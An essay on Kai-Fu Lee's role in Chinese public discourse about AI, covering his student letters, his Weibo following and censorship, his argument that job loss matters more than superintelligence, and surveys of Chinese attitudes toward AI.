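# Kai-Fu Lee's influence on Chinese public discourse about AI

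## How Lee built a mass audience in China

Kai-Fu Lee (Li Kaifu in Chinese) is a computer scientist, investor and writer who was born in Taipei in 1961 and emigrated to the United States as a boy. For some twenty years he has been one of the best-known commentators on technology in mainland China. At Carnegie Mellon University he built a speech recognition system that the Computer History Museum, in *Kai-Fu Lee*, calls the world's first to handle large-vocabulary, continuous speech from any speaker. After jobs at Apple and Silicon Graphics, he moved to Beijing in 1998 to found Microsoft's research laboratory there. He ran Google's Chinese business from 2005 to 2009, then started Innovation Works, a firm that invests in young companies and was renamed Sinovation Ventures in 2016. Since 2023 he has also headed 01.AI, which develops AI models.

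In 2017, the year his Chinese book on AI came out, Lee began telling a very large audience that AI's main danger was lost work and widening inequality, and that the answer was retraining, redistribution and new kinds of work. This argument, the jobs frame, is why he matters to the Chinese debate about AI. It competes for attention with existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A government that accepts the jobs frame will think about schools and welfare, while one that worries about existential risk has to ask whether anybody should build the most powerful systems at all.

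Whether Lee influenced that debate depends on whether influence means reach, uptake or effect. Reach is how many people could see or hear what he said, and a full lecture hall is evidence of it. Uptake is other people repeating, citing or answering his claims, as when a listener writes an essay for or against them. Effect is a change in opinion or policy that someone can trace to him. Nearly all the evidence for the years before 2017 concerns reach.

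### Letters, lectures and books

Lee's first Chinese audience was university students, who emailed him for advice. He turned his answers into open letters. In August 2004, the forum user 麦丰 (2004) posted the third letter in *微软中国研究院院长给中国学生的四封信* ("Four letters to Chinese students from the head of Microsoft Research China"). Lee had written it after Ma Jiajue, a student at Yunnan University, murdered four classmates that February. His earlier exchanges with students had been about excellence and leadership, but he wrote this letter for students who felt lost. He complained that Chinese society measures everyone on a single scale, first by marks at school and then by money and fame, and argued that real success meant becoming the best version of yourself.

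In the same letter, Lee wrote that his goal in life was to have as much influence as possible (he added the English word "impact"). When he replied to a confused student, he wrote, he would ask himself how the reply could have more influence, and all three public letters came about in this way. They answered questions he had received privately for everyone who might have asked them. Readers copied the letters, thanking 麦丰 on the forum and saving the text, and in May 2005 a moderator added the fourth letter to the same thread.

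Lee began that fourth letter on the day he answered the 1,000th question on his website for students. The site had been running for about half a year, so he had averaged five or six answers a day. The letter is a long plan for the four years of university, with advice on mathematics, English, practical programming, finding out what one enjoys and taking charge of one's life. Lee wrote that he was surprised by how many students wanted him to make their decisions. Some told him, after a few lines of introduction, that only he could say what they should do. If his account is accurate, he had authority over some of his readers as well as their attention, but it is the only evidence. Students then pressed him to write to their parents. In a forum copy of that letter, *李开复写给家长的信* (2009), he passed on their plea that parents let them try things for themselves, even if they failed.

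Lee's lectures on careers drew surprisingly large crowds. Thompson reported in *Google's China Problem (and China's Google Problem)* (2006) that touts sold tickets to one lecture for $60 and that 8,000 people attended another. The World Economic Forum's profile *Kai-Fu Lee* says he has spoken to half a million students in China. That number seems to come from Lee himself, since The Wire China, a business magazine, gives it as his own estimate. It is plausible, since he could have reached it with 500 lectures to audiences of 1,000 or just over 60 to audiences of 8,000, but it is a round number and Lee has an interest in how large his audience appears.

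Official bodies helped Lee reach students on campus. In November 2009, the Communist Youth League committee at Peking University hosted a lecture in which he presented his new firm, Innovation Works, and the university named him an instructor for students' employment and entrepreneurship, according to Peking University's *Dr. Kai-fu Lee Speaks to PKU Students on “Future of Innovation”* (2009). The lecture also helped his business by putting him in front of potential recruits. He had just raised $115 million for the firm and planned to collect ideas, hire engineers and founders, and after a year send the resulting companies to seek venture capital.

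His public relations advisers had tried to talk him out of becoming a father figure to Chinese youth, arguing that he had not grown up in the mainland. He went ahead, and in September 2005 People's Publishing House, a state press, released *Be Your Personal Best*, whose title roughly sums up the message of the third letter. Two more books for students followed in 2006 and 2007, and an autobiography in 2009. Counts of his books vary. The World Economic Forum credits him with five bestsellers in China, ChinaFile in 2017 with six bestselling books, and Caixin, in *李开复(Kai-fu Lee)*, with ten Chinese bestsellers. The Wire China counts nine business and leadership books in the early 2000s alone, four of them for young readers. None of these sources gives sales figures. The autobiography also drew a challenge from Fang Zhouzi, a campaigner against academic fraud and plagiarism, which Powell (2011)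 described in *Controversy over ex-Google China chief*.

From 2017 Sinovation also ran a summer school, DeeCamp, where students worked in teams on practical AI projects under expert mentors. Lee said the camp was a response to China's shortage of AI specialists. In 2019 it accepted just over 600 of more than 10,000 applicants and taught them in four cities, Cheng reported in *AI training camp matches mentors to students* (2019). The 2020 camp had just over 200 participants, and Lee was one of its twelve lecturers, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), which had a student on the winning team. By 2022 the camp had shrunk to 150 participants, who met online from more than ten countries, and 55 per cent of them were doctoral candidates, according to Sinovation Ventures' *DeeCamp2022 AI Training Camp and Innovation Challenge Opening Ceremony*.

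DeeCamp took a few hundred people a year, far fewer than attended Lee's lectures, but they were heading into AI research and the AI industry. If Lee shaped anyone's ideas about AI in person, the camp is a likely place. The published accounts cover projects and prizes, so what participants came to believe about AI's dangers is unknown.

### Weibo

Lee built a mass audience on Weibo, the microblogging platform that the Chinese internet company Sina launched in 2009. He had over 26 million followers in January 2013, according to *Sina Picks Kai-Fu Lee as China's Most Influential Micro-blogger*, published by the international citizen-media site Global Voices. In October, Global Voices (2013) put the number at over 51 million. His following then stopped growing, and the South China Morning Post still gave a figure of 50 million in its 2018 article *A jobless future is coming, says China tech guru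 Kai-Fu Lee*.

Part of the jump in Lee's following within 2013 may come from how followers were counted. Many reports that February gave him 30 million followers on Weibo, but Business Insider's *A Chinese Internet Executive With 30 Million Fans Says He's Been Censored* (2013) attributes that total to two networks combined, Sina's and a rival service run by Tencent. Later profiles often give a loose figure of 50 million "on social media". The plateau is harder to explain this way. It means that Lee had nearly all of these followers four years before he began making his argument about jobs, so they had followed him as a careers mentor and a commentator on Chinese life.

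Lee's follower count is at best an upper limit on his reach, because it includes abandoned accounts and people who follow hundreds of others and never see his posts. It also doesn't distinguish admirers from people who are merely curious. Fifteen years after Weibo's launch, China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, asked whether the platform had lost its vitality, and dated the start of its decline to the authorities' crackdown on its biggest accounts. A count of Lee's followers that can be dated to the 2020s is hard to find, and even a current one would not show how many still read him.

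Sina's own ranking comes a little closer to measuring how people responded to Lee's posts. He topped its list of the hundred most influential Weibo celebrities, published around the start of 2013, ahead of the television hosts He Jiong and Xie Na. He did not have the most followers. The actor Chen Kun had 61 million that autumn, according to PRI (2013). But Sina scored users on how active they were, how widely their posts spread and how often others reposted them. Lee posted often. When the South China Morning Post interviewed him for *Former Google China head Lee Kai-fu sows seeds of change*, he had written fifteen posts by the afternoon, one every hour from six in the morning. The Wire China gives a lower figure for his usual output, half a dozen a day. An obvious weakness of the ranking is that Sina was rating a star of its own platform, and many users suspected the company of working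 with the government to promote opinion leaders.

Most of his posts dealt with business and the economy. Others followed on from the letters to students, such as one in which he hoped his children would be reasonable and not just obedient. He also commented on the grievances of the day. When critics called train-booking software illegal because migrant workers could not use it, he asked whether the authorities would next ban satellite navigation and online shopping.

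### The events of 2013

Lee kept a tally of the posts that censors deleted. He published a chart on Twitter, which Global Voices reproduced in *Former President of Google China Reveals Censorship Statistics* (2013), showing 47 deletions over six separate weeks between July 2012 and March 2013. The sensitive terms included a mass rally against a wastewater project, internet freedom, the Communist Party's congress, "reform", and the thousands of dead pigs then floating in a Shanghai river.

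In January 2013, staff at *Southern Weekly*, a liberal-leaning Guangzhou newspaper, went on strike after censors altered an editorial. Lee sided with the staff, writing that covering things up would only make matters worse and that people needed the truth. He also shared several posts supporting the paper. He later told his followers "The tea was awful!!" after the police reportedly invited him to "have tea", a euphemism for a warning or an interrogation.

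In the same month he complained that the government was blocking GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In February he summarised a newspaper report that slow connections were putting foreign firms off China. A technology blog had quoted an insider as saying that Jike, a search engine belonging to the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, had spent 2 billion yuan. Quartz reported that Lee asked why taxpayers' money was going into it. On 17 February he announced on Twitter that both Sina and Tencent had silenced him for three days.

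Lee gave no reason for the ban, and reporters drew different conclusions. Morris, writing for the Daily Dot, connected it with the post about slow internet speeds, while the South China Morning Post pointed to the questions about Jike. Lee invited his followers to join him on Twitter, where he had almost a million followers according to VentureBeat, but few could because China blocks the site. He lost most of his reach for three days. His response afterwards was mild. He said in The Next Web's *Ex-Google China chief says Chinese social media is thriving* (2013) that Chinese social media was thriving and could change the country for the better. In April, Time (2013) put him on its list of the world's most influential people and called him an "icon of online freedom".

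That summer the government began a campaign against online rumours, aimed mainly at the "big Vs", the verified accounts with the largest followings. In August police arrested the investor Charles Xue, one of the most outspoken, on charges of soliciting a prostitute, and state television later showed him criticising his own online conduct. At some point in 2013 Lee and a handful of other big Vs had dinner in Beijing with the internet regulator Lu Wei. An anonymous acquaintance of Lee's told The Wire China that Lu threatened to take them all down if they carried on, and that Lee was one of the few who listened. Lee confirmed through a spokeswoman that he attended but denied this account of the dinner.

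On 5 September Lee told his followers that he had lymphoma. In October a Party magazine, *Party Building*, ran "Ten Questions for Lee Kaifu" by the commentator Zhou Xiaoping, who attacked Lee's citizenship, his motives and his defence of free speech online, and questioned whether he was ill. The big Chinese web portals republished the article, and some of Lee's supporters saw a coordinated effort to discredit him, according to ChinaFile's *Former Google China Chief Faces Online Attacks*. Most Weibo users dismissed the charges. Some answered with ten questions for Zhou, whose own background soon came under scrutiny, as Blum described in *Outspoken critic of ex-Google China chief Lee Kai-fu receives criticism*. Instead of replying directly, Lee posted a passage by the novelist T. H. White about learning something as the best cure for sadness.

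The quarrel drew a large public response, both hostile and friendly, and an official magazine would hardly have bothered with Lee if nobody read him. But the quarrel was about politics and character, not AI.

### Whether his subject changed

Lee went back to work in Beijing in 2015, after seventeen months of treatment and with 51 million followers, as Chan and Wan reported in *Popular commentator Lee Kai-fu won't let illness keep him away from work*. The Wire China describes his posts from 2015 on as "decidedly apolitical", but it gives no count of posts and does not claim that technology replaced politics. Even at the height of his fame as a critic, he had written mostly about business and the economy, so the change may have been smaller than the contrast with early 2013 suggests. Measuring it would take a sample of his posts from before and after, sorted by topic, with some allowance for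 the ones that censors removed. The cause is also uncertain. Fear of the regulator could explain the change, and so could his stage IV cancer, which he has said made him rethink the meaning of his life.

Lee's turn to AI is easier to see in his other channels. The book on AI and the first DeeCamp both date from 2017. In March 2019 he gave a talk entirely about AI in Hong Kong, where CUHK reported that more than a thousand people filled the hall. He gave a similar talk at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In August 2026 he launched a new Chinese book on AI at a Peking University forum. Beijing Daily covered the launch in *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026).

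## The argument that jobs are the real danger, 2017 to 2021

In May 2017, Lee and Wang Yonggang, a former Google engineer, published *Artificial Intelligence* in Chinese. They predicted that AI would soon replace about half of existing jobs, as Xing (2017) reported in *Shaping a smart world*. Their rule of thumb was that a job was vulnerable if it took less than five seconds of thinking. But they also wrote that new jobs would appear, that at least half of people should find work alongside machines, and that unemployment would be less serious than many feared. One chapter listed what AI could not achieve, including reasoning across different fields, imagination, emotions and self-awareness.

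Other people in China were writing about AI and jobs that spring. Li Yanhong, the founder of the search company Baidu, published a book on AI in April, and in its preface the novelist Liu Cixin warned of waves of unemployment and endless conflict if society adapted too slowly. Because this warning was published before Lee's book, it is hard to credit Lee alone with the later spread of the worry.

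On 24 June 2017 the New York Times published Lee's English essay *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, in which he argued in full that the real danger was to jobs. He first discussed the singularity, a supposed point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and changes the world beyond prediction. He found it interesting to think about but not pressing, since it might not come for hundreds of years, if ever. He described existing AI as only a tool, but one that would destroy jobs on a huge scale without replacing them. The essay was much gloomier than his Chinese book, in which Xing had found comfort a month earlier.

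### How AI would take the jobs

Lee used "AI" to mean "narrow" AI, software that learns from a mass of data in one field to pursue one goal. His favourite example was lending. In *The Human Promise of the AI Revolution* (2018), a Wall Street Journal essay adapted from his book *AI Superpowers*, he wrote that a loan officer looks at a few crude measures such as income, age and credit score. A program can weigh thousands of minor ones, such as which web browser applicants use and how often they buy groceries. Each of these is almost useless alone for predicting whether someone will repay, but together they predict it better than the best loan officer can. Lee had seen this through his firm's investment in Smart Finance, a lending app. In *A Blueprint for Coexistence with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 essay for Wired, he wrote that the app was on course to make about 30 million loans that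 year.

Optimists replied that earlier machines had also destroyed jobs and that more jobs had followed. Lee thought AI was different because it took over whole tasks. The steam engine and electricity had split a craftsman's work into simple steps that dozens of factory workers could do, so employment grew. A program that decides on a loan leaves no simpler steps for the loan officer. Lee also thought AI would spread much faster. In *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, an IEEE Spectrum interview about his book, he said that earlier revolutions took a century or more, while this one would take about a generation. He added that he would agree with the optimists if there were enough time.

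That concession means his argument depends on how fast companies adopt AI. If they adopt it slowly, people have time to invent new work, and by Lee's own account much of the crisis goes away. Language Log's *The Real Threat of AI*, a blog post published within days of the New York Times essay, raised the possibility that progress would be slower and harder than he suggested.

Lee expected the profits from AI to go to a few firms, because a company with more data makes a better product, which attracts more users, who supply more data. The United States and China already had such firms and could tax them to support displaced workers. Other countries would have the unemployment without the tax revenue, and a large population, once an advantage in manufacturing, would become a burden. Lee thought these countries would have to let American or Chinese companies keep profiting from their users in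 return for welfare money. In *We Are Here To Create* (2018), a talk for the website Edge, he called such a country a vassal state.

### Safe jobs and unsafe jobs

In the Wall Street Journal essay, Lee sorted jobs by how repetitive they were and how much they depended on dealing with people. Insurance adjusters do repetitive work with little human contact, so AI would probably take over the whole job. Much of a doctor's work is repetitive too, but patients want a person in the room, so AI would make the diagnosis and the doctor would explain it, listen and reassure. Lee considered social workers and chief executives safe because their work called for creativity, strategy or social skill that AI lacked. Robots were also too clumsy to look after an elderly person or a baby.

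Lee told IEEE Spectrum that the new kind of doctor might need four years of training instead of ten, so health care would become cheaper and employ many more people. In Wired he called this doctor a "doctor of love", who might encourage a patient by mentioning that Lee had survived the same lymphoma. Lee said his illness had led him to the idea. He had regretted not spending more time with the people he loved, and he concluded that machines could not supply love.

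Lee thought a job could be safe from AI and still be a poor one. He put hairstylists and home care nurses in the same safe group as chief executives, but he expected the hairstylists and nurses to compete with a huge pool of people who had lost other work.

He was inconsistent about how safe these jobs were. In September 2018 he wrote that they were safe "at least for now". Four months later, in an essay for Time, *Artificial Intelligence Is Powerful—And Misunderstood* (2019), he wrote that creative jobs, complex strategic jobs, compassionate jobs and jobs that did not yet exist were "not at risk at all". The same week, China Daily's *Will an AI take YOUR job in 2019?* (2019) included his list of ten jobs that AI could not replace, among them fiction writers, scientists and computer engineers.

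### Paying people to care for each other

Many in Silicon Valley favoured universal basic income (UBI), a fixed payment from the state to every citizen, whatever their work or means. In June 2017 Lee proposed a conditional version, only for people in need who trained for a new job or did voluntary service. By October he had attacked unconditional UBI in a Washington Post article, *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2017).

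His main objection was that entrepreneurs assumed displaced workers were like themselves. A founder with skills and contacts might use a modest income to start a company, but a truck driver could not know which occupations would survive and might spend the money training for another job that AI was about to take. Lee wanted the state to guarantee food, shelter and basic health care, support creative education, expand jobs that involve human contact, encourage volunteering and change how society values work. He told IEEE Spectrum that cash could not replace the sense of purpose people got from a job, and he feared depression, drug abuse and suicide among those who lost theirs.

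In *AI Superpowers*, Lee considered Silicon Valley's proposals for shorter hours, retraining and redistribution. According to SF Magazine, he thought the first two were important but inadequate in the long run. His alternative to universal basic income was a social investment stipend, a government salary for people who spend their time on care, community service or education. Care included raising small children and helping ageing parents. Community service could mean leading an after-school club or recording old people's memories, and education ranged from professional training to classes that turned a hobby into a career.

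Lee did not say in the Wall Street Journal how large the stipend should be or what it would cost. He admitted that many questions remained and that whether it could be paid for would depend on how AI affected the economy. His account of where the profits would go suggests that few governments outside the United States and China could afford it.

He also did not advocate the stipend consistently. At the Asia Society in New York, he preferred subsidies for modestly paid professions such as teaching, according to *Why a Leading AI Expert Is So Optimistic About Humanity's Future*. In *Give the A.I. Economy a Human Touch*, an essay he wrote during the pandemic, he called for subsidised vocational courses and did not mention the stipend.

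Lee had a stake in the disruption he described. In October 2021 he said that 80 per cent of the AI companies Sinovation invested in aimed mainly to replace people, as Parsons (2021) reported in *Twenty Years From Now*. His remedy required high taxes on successful AI companies, so his focus on jobs was not purely self-serving. But he treated the technology itself as unstoppable. He told IEEE Spectrum that if Americans held back driverless trucks to protect drivers, Chinese companies would perfect the trucks and export them.

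### What Chinese readers were told

Sinovation translated Lee's English essays into Chinese, usually adding an introduction. The day after the Washington Post essay appeared, the technology site 36Kr published Sinovation's translation under a headline calling Silicon Valley's big names naive for thinking that handouts would solve unemployment. The translation's opening sentence was milder than the original. Lee wrote in English that half of all jobs would "disappear" in the next decade, while in the Chinese version about half would no longer need human labour.

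The Chinese version of the Wall Street Journal essay was fuller than the English. In it Lee, who had first won his audience as a mentor to students, told readers that a good degree would no longer guarantee a secure job. He wrote that technology companies should lead the creation of more humane jobs, and he insisted that the stipend, which the translators called a "social contribution salary", was not a way to control people's daily lives. The translators also kept his warning that severe inequality makes political institutions fragile.

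Lee's dismissal of existential risk also reached Chinese readers. When Sinovation republished an essay he had written for Quartz in 2017, the introduction quoted him as saying that talk of superintelligence and human extinction had no engineering basis. He said that worrying too much about it would distract the public from AI's opportunities and from more urgent problems, and compared this to picking up sesame seeds and dropping the watermelon. The news site Huanqiu had already reported Lee's view that it would be centuries before machines controlled people.

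Jobs were less prominent in his campus talks. At Tsinghua University's Schwarzman College, he said AI would gradually take over some routine work within five to fifteen years, and he listed this alongside privacy, security and biased data. He spent much of the talk on the growth of AI in China and the United States. The college's report of his online talk during the pandemic covers China's advantages and AI's technical limits and does not mention job losses. Both accounts are the college's summaries, so he may have said more.

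### The forecasts

Lee often said that AI would affect about half of all jobs, but he meant different things by it. On 1 November 2017 he told a conference at MIT that AI could do half of current job tasks within 10 to 15 years (Klein, 2017, *The Full Impact of AI May Still Be Unclear*). Twelve days later he said on CNBC that AI would take over half of all jobs within a decade (Futurism, *Former Google China President Says AI Will Take Over Jobs Sooner*). These predictions differ because if a machine can do half the tasks in a job, an employer might keep the worker and change the duties.

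Lee's forecast of 40 per cent in 15 years dates from January 2019, when he made it on the American television programme *60 Minutes*. The *AI Superpowers* website dates the broadcast to 13 January. Lee first said that technology would displace about 40 per cent of the world's jobs, then changed the word to "displaceable" when the interviewer repeated the claim, according to the CBS News transcript, *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*. Reisinger (2019) had reported the forecast three days before the broadcast in *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years*, writing that robots will replace these jobs.

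| Where and when | What Lee forecast | Falls due | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, October 2017 | About half of jobs disappear within a decade | 2027 | The job is gone |
| MIT, November 2017 | AI can do half of job tasks in 10 to 15 years | 2027 to 2032 | AI could do the work |
| CNBC, November 2017 | AI takes over half of jobs within a decade | 2027 | The job is gone |
| Edge, March 2018 | Machines replace half of jobs in 15 or 20 years | 2033 to 2038 | The job is gone |
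| *AI Superpowers*, September 2018, as Lee later restated it | AI and automation can do 40 to 50 per cent of jobs | 2033 | AI could do the work |
| *60 Minutes*, January 2019 | About 40 per cent of jobs are displaceable in 15 years | 2034 | AI could do the work |

Employment figures can show whether a job has gone but not whether AI could do it, because a company may keep its staff for reasons of cost, law or customers' preferences. The 2033 and 2034 forecasts could therefore come true without mass unemployment.

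The press sometimes confused jobs at risk of automation with jobs that would disappear, and so did Lee. In Wired, he based his figure of half on a 2013 Oxford study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who had estimated only how many American jobs were at high risk of automation. His timeline also varied. He told IEEE Spectrum that it was debatable whether the jobs would disappear in 15, 20 or 30 years. In October 2021 he expected displacement to peak in five to fifteen years and unemployment to take 20 to 25 years to level off.

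### Why he dismissed superintelligence

Lee argued that both the hopes and the fears about superintelligence depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks a human brain can. Nobody knew how to build AGI, and he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that it would take several fundamental breakthroughs, each perhaps many decades or even centuries away.

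Lee gave his fullest reasons in the Edge talk. He argued that companies were only finding new uses for one invention, deep learning, in which software learns patterns from very large amounts of data. He counted it as the only breakthrough of its kind in sixty years. In his view, people who expected a singularity saw AI spreading at an exponential rate and wrongly assumed that inventions would keep coming at that rate too. He also said that AI had no self-awareness and so no desire to dominate anyone. On *60 Minutes* he ruled out AGI for the next 30 years and said it might never come, citing his belief in the sanctity of the soul.

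Lee's description fit the AI of 2017 fairly well, but he also used it to draw conclusions about the future. He argued that some jobs were safe and that AGI was distant because AI could not do things such as create, plan and reason across subjects. If new systems acquired those abilities, he would be wrong about both.

Even without hindsight, the argument had gaps. Lee's claim that nobody could predict breakthroughs is a fair reply to someone who expects AGI next year, but it also undermines his own confidence that AGI was at least 30 years away. One breakthrough as large as deep learning in sixty years is very little to calculate from. If such breakthroughs came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more within 30 years would be about 40 per cent, and the chance of two or more about 9 per cent. Lee's conclusion depends on AGI needing several of them, which he asserted but could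 not show.

His point about desire is even weaker because it doesn't address the fear he attributed to pessimists in the Wall Street Journal, that people would lose the ability to understand or control self-improving programs. A program could escape control by pursuing a badly chosen goal, without wanting to dominate anyone.

Lee conceded in Wired that he could not absolutely guarantee that scientists would never make the breakthroughs that might truly threaten people. The case for helping displaced workers does not depend on AGI being impossible, because it requires only that job losses be likely and soon.

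### Autonomous weapons and other dangers

Besides job losses, Lee warned in Time in 2019 that terrorists might hack driverless cars, and that AI could worsen bias and be used to manipulate people. He was much less forthcoming about state surveillance. CBS News had filmed Face++, a face recognition company he had funded, identifying people on the street. When asked whether governments would use AI to crush dissent, he said that his firm did not invest in that area and was not studying the problem deeply.

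Lee gave his starkest warning in *The Third Revolution in Warfare*, a September 2021 Atlantic essay adapted from *AI 2041*, a book he wrote with the science fiction writer Chen Qiufan. Autonomous weapons find, choose and kill their targets without human involvement. Lee wrote that an experienced hobbyist could build an assassin drone for less than $1,000, and that a swarm of 10,000 drones able to wipe out half a city might cost as little as $10 million. The threat of retaliation restrains nuclear powers but would not deter an attacker nobody could trace. Rapid exchanges between machines might escalate to nuclear war. He called this a possible "existential disaster" and said that autonomous weapons threatened humanity.

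This qualifies his dismissal of existential risk without reversing it. He accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent or wanting anything. In his own summary of *AI 2041*, he still ruled out superintelligence within twenty years, because faster computers alone would not give AI creativity or common sense. In the *Atlantic*, he treated that lack of common sense as a danger, since a weapon that cannot reason beyond its narrow task cannot understand the consequences of what it does.

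For most of AI's problems, Lee preferred technical fixes to bans. People had dealt with electrocution by inventing circuit breakers, he wrote, and he recommended methods that let AI learn from personal data without collecting it in one place. He was less hopeful about autonomous weapons. Requiring a human to approve each killing would be hard to enforce and would give up the speed that made the weapons attractive. The United States, Britain and Russia also opposed a ban. In October 2021, Parsons reported, Lee suggested legislation and built-in hardware that detects misuse, but he feared that it might take a catastrophe to make governments act.

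## How the argument was received in China and abroad

Chinese journalists quickly took up Lee's New York Times essay. On 26 June 2017, two days after it appeared, Zhang Zhiying summarised it for Huanqiu under a headline that paired Lee with Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba. Ma had warned that AI might bring on a third world war, and that job losses to AI would make people unhappier over the next thirty years. Zhang reported Lee's reasoning accurately, including his prediction that poorer countries would become dependent on China or the United States. But the comparison presented Lee as one of two famous businessmen with the same worry, and Ma was the better known.

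A few weeks later, Zhu Yehua opened an article in the Chinese journal *Science and Technology Review* with Lee's essay and used it to introduce two opposed camps on whether AI threatens humanity. Zhu thought the threat to jobs was familiar, but Lee's warning about an unbalanced world economy and a shift in global power seemed new. Zhu then discussed Lee alongside Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, the best-known pessimists. The other camp included John Cioffi, an American engineer who told a Chinese internet conference not to exaggerate the threat, and Deng Zhidong of Tsinghua University, who thought human-level AI was still very far off. Two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Wang Feiyue and Yi Jianqiang, had told the *People's Daily* that work would change form rather than disappear.

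Lee belonged to neither camp. He agreed with Deng about human-level AI and disagreed with Wang and Yi about jobs. Zhu quoted his remark that AI is a tool and not a form of intelligence, but left out his view that concern about the singularity could wait. Zhu's article is therefore good evidence that others took up Lee's ideas, but it does not preserve the distinction he cared about most, between losing work and losing control.

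### What people discussed online

Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, studied a much larger set of opinions. They searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" on WeChat, the country's most popular social media platform, and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. After discarding duplicates, plain news reports and very short answers, they hand-coded 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu posts published between November 2014 and the end of 2020. Researchers had written 47.1 per cent of the WeChat articles, members of the general public had written 65.3 per cent of the Zhihu posts, and the two groups had different concerns.

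| Concern | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility when AI fails | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| Bias and discrimination | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| "Concerns for humanity" | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Inequality and the digital divide | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| Employment | 8% | 11.7% |
| Human autonomy | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Systems nobody can understand | 5.6% | 2.3% |

Jobs came up more often than "concerns for humanity" on Zhihu and slightly less often on WeChat, but did not dominate the debate even on Zhihu. Mao and Shi-Kupfer's "concerns for humanity" category includes fears of isolation and of care without compassion as well as existential risk.

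Like Lee, some Zhihu users argued that people and AI complement each other, with machines doing the repetitive work and people doing the creative and emotional work. This view appeared in 11.3 per cent of posts. One user thought a robot could take over a teacher's drills but never awaken a pupil's mind. The most common recommendation on Zhihu, at 28.3 per cent of the total, was that people adapt by improving themselves and learning new skills, whereas Lee wanted the state to pay for care and community service. One user with Marxist views went further than Lee and predicted that wage labour would end if capitalists disappeared.

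Mao and Shi-Kupfer do not name Lee. Their omission is weak evidence about his influence, because they recorded which foreign sources people cited, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the historian Yuval Harari, but not which Chinese ones. Dozens of the posts could have cited Lee without this appearing in the results.

In the other, broader study, *Contested Chinese dreams of AI?* (2022, first published online in 2020), Zeng, Chan and Schäfer compared articles about AI on WeChat and *People's Daily Online*, the website of the Party's newspaper. They used software to sort some 140,000 articles from 2015 to 2018 by topic, and combined this with closer reading. They had expected WeChat users to challenge the official view, but found the two platforms surprisingly similar. Companies and government bodies dominated both, most articles were about AI's economic potential, and the tone was strongly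 positive, with little critical debate. They found no prevalent topic on the newspaper's site concerning social or ethical questions. They give no separate share for jobs or existential risk in their main findings, and neither their abstract nor their reference list mentions Lee.

The studies seem to conflict because they sampled differently. A search for "AI ethics" will find people who are worried about AI. Zeng and colleagues looked at all writing about AI, and only a small minority of those writers expressed worries.

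Neither team could have isolated Lee's effect without knowing who had read him and what those readers would have thought otherwise. Comparing posts from before and after his essay would not solve this, because other events happened around the same time. In May 2017 Google's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, China's best Go player, and Lee published his Chinese book. His essay followed in June and the government's national AI plan in July. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found that Zhihu users raised science-fiction threats to the human race mostly before 2018. This is consistent with Lee having had an influence, but alarm over AlphaGo may simply have faded. A better test would be to search other people's posts for his distinctive ideas, such as the five-second rule or the stipend for care work, though this would measure only how widely people took up those ideas.

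### Optimism and unease

Recent surveys show that the Chinese public is very optimistic about AI. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 69 per cent of people in China and 35 per cent of Americans said the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents and less than 45 per cent of Americans thought AI more beneficial than harmful.

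These questions are about AI in general, so someone who fears for their own job can still answer them positively. Accounts differ on how worried people are about work. Bai Guo, a professor at a Shanghai business school, told The New York Times that unemployment and inequality still felt remote to Chinese consumers. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* describes a more anxious mood. Jokes about being replaced had spread widely online, and a developer had created a tool called colleague.skill that promised to "distill" co-workers so they would stay useful after AI took their jobs. Chinese households spend 17.1 per cent of their income on education, in the hope of securing the kind of office work that AI now threatens. Asterisk adds that outsiders may struggle to tell hope from dread in people who remember the mass redundancies of the 1990s. The Ideas Letter's *The People's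 Republic of Techno-Optimists* describes the fear as one of becoming obsolete by failing to master AI fast enough.

Social media is also less uniformly positive about AI than the surveys. In *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, Zhang (2025) analysed 20,037 Weibo posts on AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions mostly wrote about complying with the rules, while ordinary users expressed a range of emotions and especially favoured satire. ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence* translated a satirical catalogue of AI blunders by a humour blogger. The blogger had more than 30 million Weibo followers and, like Lee, could reach tens of millions of people on the platform with an opinion about AI.

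This optimism is consistent with Lee's influence, since he was optimistic about AI as a whole, but most other explanations for it are stronger.

### Other explanations for the Chinese debate

The government is the most obvious source of Chinese enthusiasm for AI other than Lee. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces Chinese AI policy since 2017 to two competing aims, control and growth. The national plan of July 2017 listed guiding public opinion among its key tasks. In August 2025 the government announced that AI should penetrate more than 70 per cent of society by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. An official effort on this scale would probably have produced a great deal of enthusiasm even without Lee's writing.

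Chinese censors have deleted posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state media have likened worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement, The New York Times reported. China also allows no independent trade unions, which are among AI's loudest critics in the West. These facts help explain why the debate is optimistic, but they make the interest in jobs on Zhihu harder to explain, because official pressure should have made it rarer. Self-interest is a simpler explanation, since many Zhihu users are students or work in technology and could see without Lee's help that software might do their work.

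Economic growth matters as well, because people whose lives improved enormously within a few decades, with new technology at every step, have good reason to expect more of the same. The writer Afra Wang gave the example of her grandmother, who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now has delivery drones flying over her flat. Growth has since slowed, so it explains the optimism of 2017 better than that of 2026.

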